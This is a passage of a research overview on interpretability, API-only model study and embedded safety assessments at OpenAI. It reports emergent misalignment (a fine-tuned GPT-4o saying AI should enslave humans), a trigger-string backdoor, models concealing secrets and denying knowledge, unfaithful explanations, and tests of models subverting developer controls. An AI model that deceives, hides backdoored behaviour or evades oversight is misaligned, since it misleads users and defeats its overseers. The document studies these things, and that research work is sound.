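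Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the J-lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model was using "spider" to reach its answer, the researchers replaced the activation's "spider" component with an equivalent "ant" component, and the answer changed to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence that the swaps did not work simply because the "spider" direction contained some of the answer "8".

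The J-lens also gives a clear case of a model using a representation in one task and not in another. When Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. When the researchers asked for a famous author in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish after the swap, so it must have been using some other representation of the language that the lens did not reveal.

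The lens also has no entry for a concept that takes more than one token to name. Its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly unreadable, and at later layers the top words sometimes make no sense. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, reports a successful replication on Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 texts. The reviewer considers the lens good for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. A reader who commented on the review had used the lens to detect when a model followed a hint without saying so. It scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a classifier that only counted words, and the gap was too small to pass the test the reader had set in advance. On control examples with nothing hidden, the lens scored 0.591, which the reader regarded as chance, so the lens had not produced a false signal.

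### The return to neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed hard to interpret. Cammarata, one of the people who had reported that problem, now thinks the field gave up on neurons too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he recalls that the 2023 project he started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He now counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles, and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a modern open model, roughly 90% of poles have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

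The two percentages measure different things. The 2023 figure comes from GPT-4's attempts to predict activations in a different model, while the new one comes from preliminary audits with better tools. Cammarata says the number depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations to include.

Cammarata's larger claim is that the different things a neuron responds to usually develop from one another. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition implies that the things a neuron responds to can be unrelated, because the model combines features that rarely interfere with each other. His best evidence comes from the image model InceptionV1, whose last layer once had almost no interpretable neurons. After improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he could easily interpret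 99 to 100% of them. In smaller versions, the neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general, rather than combining unrelated ones. The weakness of his claim is that "related" is vague. Someone who had not watched the neuron develop would probably call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, and a sufficiently inventive observer could connect almost any two things.

Tests that depend less on such judgements are therefore more convincing. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small networks, or experts. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those experts to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. So most of these neurons' effect on the model's predictions comes from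 strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron they examined and checked its accuracy. Given the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy because, as Huang and colleagues pointed out, random text seldom contains the near misses that would expose a description as too broad. In a harder test, they switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo, so the descriptions captured much of what the rest of the model used from the neuron, which the 2023 scores had not measured.

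The results above come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. In all four model families that don't use a mixture of experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed still rose, because the larger models have many more of them.

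| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The reply also qualifies the 92.2% figure. Goodfire's model has one expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. Neurons in the other experts may look selective because the model has already sorted the tokens they receive. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet tried this on Goodfire's model.

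None of this contradicts the 90% estimate, because the reply only counts neurons and doesn't cover what they do. A neuron could have a single clear job and still be one of 286,000 needed to predict the next token. Neurons with clear jobs would make it much easier to list a model's concepts, and the list would not depend on the random starting weights of a second network. Explaining a particular answer would still require working out how a very large number of neurons combine. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% estimate in a separate study.

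## What can be learned through an API alone

OpenAI's API reveals less about its most capable models than about some of its smaller ones. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main text service, a response contains text and, on request, log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote and to a few alternatives. Customers can also request the model's step-by-step reasoning in encrypted form, which they can pass back in a later request but can't read.

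Log probabilities are available only when the model's reasoning is switched off. This is possible with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as models whose reasoning can't be switched off. The GPT-6.2 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog*, dated November 17, 2026, doesn't mention log probabilities. Even where OpenAI supports them, requests for them can fail. One user found that GPT-5.2 returned an error whenever they requested two or more alternatives per token, according to the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*.

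A researcher without log probabilities can ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the true probability of "yes" is 0.5, then 400 repetitions give an estimate with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. But counting is almost useless for an answer with a probability of one in a million, and the counted answers come after reasoning that the researcher can't see.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, has let outsiders change a model as well as query it, but OpenAI is phasing it out. It stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning in May 2026, and existing customers can't create new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires the model they were built on, which it will do for GPT-4o on January 14. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a model, so it can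 retire one before a research grant's 12-month credits run out.

### What the outputs leave open

Suppose OpenAI returned every probability for every prompt. A researcher still couldn't recover the model's activations exactly. To produce its output, a model multiplies its final activation h by a grid of weights, W, which gives each token a score, and then converts the scores to probabilities. Let A be any invertible matrix, meaning a grid of numbers whose effect another grid, A⁻¹, can undo. Then

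W h = (W A⁻¹)(A h)

A model with output weights WA⁻¹ and final activation Ah therefore produces the same scores as the original. For example, suppose there are two tokens, h is (2, 1), and W is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged. The scores are then 2 and 1. If A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the new activation Ah is (2 + 1, 1) = (3, 1). The new output weights have the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), so the scores are still 3 − 1 = 2 and 1. Someone who sees only the outputs can't tell whether the activation was (2, 1) or (3, 1).

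Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that this is the only ambiguity left at the last layer if both models compute scores in this way, have final activations of the same length, and give identical probabilities after every possible text. A diversity condition also requires the activations and the tokens' output weights to vary in enough directions to span the whole space.

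The difference between a token's log probability and a reference token's equals the difference between their output weights, multiplied by the final activation h. Stacking these weight differences for as many tokens as h has numbers gives a square matrix L. The second model has its own matrix L′ for the same tokens and its own final activation h′. Because the two models give the same probabilities, L h = L′ h′. If both matrices are invertible, h′ = L′⁻¹L h, so a single matrix converts the first model's final activations into the second's for every text.

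Researchers have come close to this limit on real models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the output weights of two small OpenAI models, up to a change of this kind, for less than $20 in API queries. They combined log probabilities with a setting that let customers raise or lower a token's score. OpenAI restricted the API in response.

The ambiguity only partly undermines the idea of concepts as directions. As with a change of units, the reading weights can change to match the new activations, so anything that can be read from one model with a weighted sum can also be read from the other. However, the outputs don't determine the geometry of the activations. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but A turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. API access alone therefore can't support a claim that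 two concepts are independent because their directions are perpendicular.

The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, so a model's outputs determine even less about them. Llama adds 8 and 6 to find the month six months after August, but a model could give the same answers from a memorised table of 144 entries, one for each combination of a starting month and a number of months from 1 to 12.

### Maps made from a model's answers

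Methods that use only an API can still describe a model's judgements in detail. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du et al., 2025) used the odd-one-out task from psychology. Models were given three objects at a time, from a set of 1,854 everyday objects, and asked which was least like the other two. GPT-3.5 worked from the objects' names and descriptions, and Google's Gemini Pro Vision from pictures. The study collected 4.7 million judgements, which cover less than half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible trios.

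From these judgements the researchers built a map that gives each object 66 numbers, none of them negative. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their numbers, and the map predicts that a model will pair objects i and j, leaving out k, with probability

e^s(i,j) / (e^s(i,j) + e^s(i,k) + e^s(j,k))

With only two numbers per object, a dog might be (2, 0), a cat (1.5, 0) and a hammer (0, 2). The dog and cat have a similarity of 3, and each other pair has a similarity of 0, so the map predicts that the hammer is the odd one out 91% of the time. Fitting adjusts the numbers until the predictions match the judgements, with a penalty that pushes most numbers towards zero. People could interpret many of the resulting 66 dimensions, which resembled those from human judgements. The maps also partly predicted activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places.

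This is good evidence that the models' judgements follow distinctions people recognise. But the 66 dimensions belong to the map the researchers fitted, not to any layer of GPT-3.5. Rotating the map leaves every similarity unchanged, so these particular dimensions result from the ban on negative numbers and the penalty. A program that stored each answer in a table would produce the same map. To show that GPT-3.5 uses such a dimension, someone would have to find it in the activations and change it.

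*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method for estimating which parts of a prompt influenced an answer. The researchers train a second network to tell a model's real pairs of prompts and answers from mismatched ones. They then train a third to pick out the prompt sentences that best match a chosen sentence of the answer. They use "concept" to mean a sentence, not a distinction inside the model. They describe their method as observational, not causal. An API user can test influence more directly by deleting a sentence from the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes.

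When a model is asked why it gave an answer, its explanation may leave out what influenced it. Rezaee and colleagues also object that asking is circular, since it relies on the process the researcher wants to check. Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested such explanations in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing hints to multiple-choice questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer, and asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to explain their reasoning before answering. The hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, yet the explanations almost never mentioned the hints. Newer models may do better, but the test needs only an API and is easy to repeat.

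### Emergent misalignment, from outside and inside

The most important discovery that outsiders have made through OpenAI's API is probably emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. Betley and colleagues (2025) reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans, or gave harmful advice. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

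Their control experiments narrowed down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. So the insecure code was not enough by itself. The effect also depended on the setting, in which the assistant appeared to be deceiving the user. The researchers could establish this causal link without access to activations because they intervened on the training data.

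Researchers using only the API couldn't see what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, who had access to the model's activations, studied this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the activations before and after fine-tuning and looked for directions that had become stronger. One, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was strongest in texts quoting morally dubious characters. Adding this direction to the original model's activations made it give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations made them behave better.

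The name comes from reading the texts in which the direction was strongest, so it is open to the same doubts as other labels for dictionary directions. The evidence that the direction affects behaviour is much firmer, because pushing the model either way along it had the expected results. OpenAI would hardly have known which two models to compare without the API study, though that study could support only a guess about the mechanism. Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour, which requires the ability to fine-tune the model but not access to its internals.

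New organisations can no longer run the original experiment through OpenAI's self-serve platform, and from January nobody can. Researchers can use open models instead. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect in open models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. In a companion paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, the same group found that removing a direction taken from one misaligned version of Qwen2.5-14B also sharply reduced misbehaviour in versions trained on different data. This result is close to what OpenAI found in GPT-4o, and the researchers obtained it without OpenAI's help.

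### Inside and outside tools on the same tasks

Different studies ask different questions, so comparing them can't show how much access to a model's internals helps. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) compares tools with and without this access on the same tasks. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model, further trained to answer questions about activations. The researchers take activations from the model being studied, add them to placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, and ask a question in ordinary English, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" About a million training examples teach the oracle to answer questions about a model's hidden instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and predict the words before or after the point where the activation came from. Training takes about 10 hours on one high-end chip for an 8-billion-parameter model.

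Three of the four tasks involved secrets. In the first, 20 models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. In the second, models had learned the user's gender and used it in their answers, but denied knowing it when asked. In the third, a model followed encoded instructions without ever revealing them. The oracle beat the other inside tools on all three tasks. It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best of the other tools, and identified the hidden instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

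The outside tools did surprisingly well. The best one had the model continue the user's side of the conversation from an opening such as "The secret is". The oracle equalled or beat this method on two of the three tasks, but on the third, this method beat every inside tool using only text. OpenAI's customers can't use it in this form because the API's output is always in the assistant's role. How much a researcher can learn from text therefore depends on which kinds of text the provider lets the model produce.

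The fourth task was to find out what a model had been fine-tuned to do. Karvonen and colleagues trained six models on bad medical, risky financial or dangerous sports advice, mixed with ordinary conversations. Only one became broadly misaligned, so unrelated questions would have revealed little about the other five. The oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and in one example it identified risky financial advice even though the prompt was innocuous. The oracle matched or beat the best competitor of either kind on three of the four tasks.

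Inside access gave better results here, but the advantage was smaller than the difference in access might suggest. The researchers also knew what kind of secret each model held and could ask about it directly, whereas an auditor of a new model may not know what to look for.

### Whether audits need inside access

Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send queries will miss too much. An auditor with the weights can calculate which small changes to a prompt push the model towards harmful output, instead of searching by trial and error. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to reveal abilities that normally stay hidden, and look for the cause of a failure. They also want auditors to see documents and training data. To address the risk of theft, they propose that auditors work in secure facilities, or through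 an API that runs their analyses without giving them the weights.

Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to be misaligned only when a particular string appeared in the prompt. An auditor who doesn't know the string can question such a model for weeks and see nothing wrong. Access to the model's internals would give the auditor more ways to search, but it would not guarantee success, since the relevant activations may also appear only when the string does.

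The case for outside methods is that many audits concern behaviour, which is observable. An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice can ask it for medical advice, and a dangerous answer is conclusive whatever the mechanism. Researchers also discovered emergent misalignment through an API. The work on Qwen suggests that open models may be good enough for questions about mechanism. I would rely on outside tests to find a fault but not to rule one out, because passing them is only weak evidence that a model will never misbehave. Studying an open model also can't show what happened in the training of a particular closed one.

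Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers need more than access to weights and activations. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in arose well before the final version of a model, which was usually the only version outside testers received. Some risks also depend on how a company uses its models internally and whether its monitoring covers them all, which testers can't learn from the finished model's activations.

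### The assessors OpenAI let in

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to work inside the company. METR measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be, and Transluce is a nonprofit that studies model behaviour. Goodfire's part is the most relevant to concepts. Its interpretability researchers will analyse model internals to monitor training runs, find faults in them and improve alignment, according to OpenAI's statement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

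The other three have different tasks. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's staff will be able to read the models' raw reasoning, which API customers receive only in encrypted form.

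The public may not learn everything the assessors find. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI may ask it to remove non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, don't allow OpenAI to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce and Apollo may both say publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

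Critics compare this access with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list.

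Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI's description partly supports this view, since OpenAI names its own researchers as the primary audience for the findings. OpenAI also says that Goodfire will publish findings as the work goes on. Without those publications, outsiders would know that someone independent has examined the concepts inside OpenAI's models, but not what they found.
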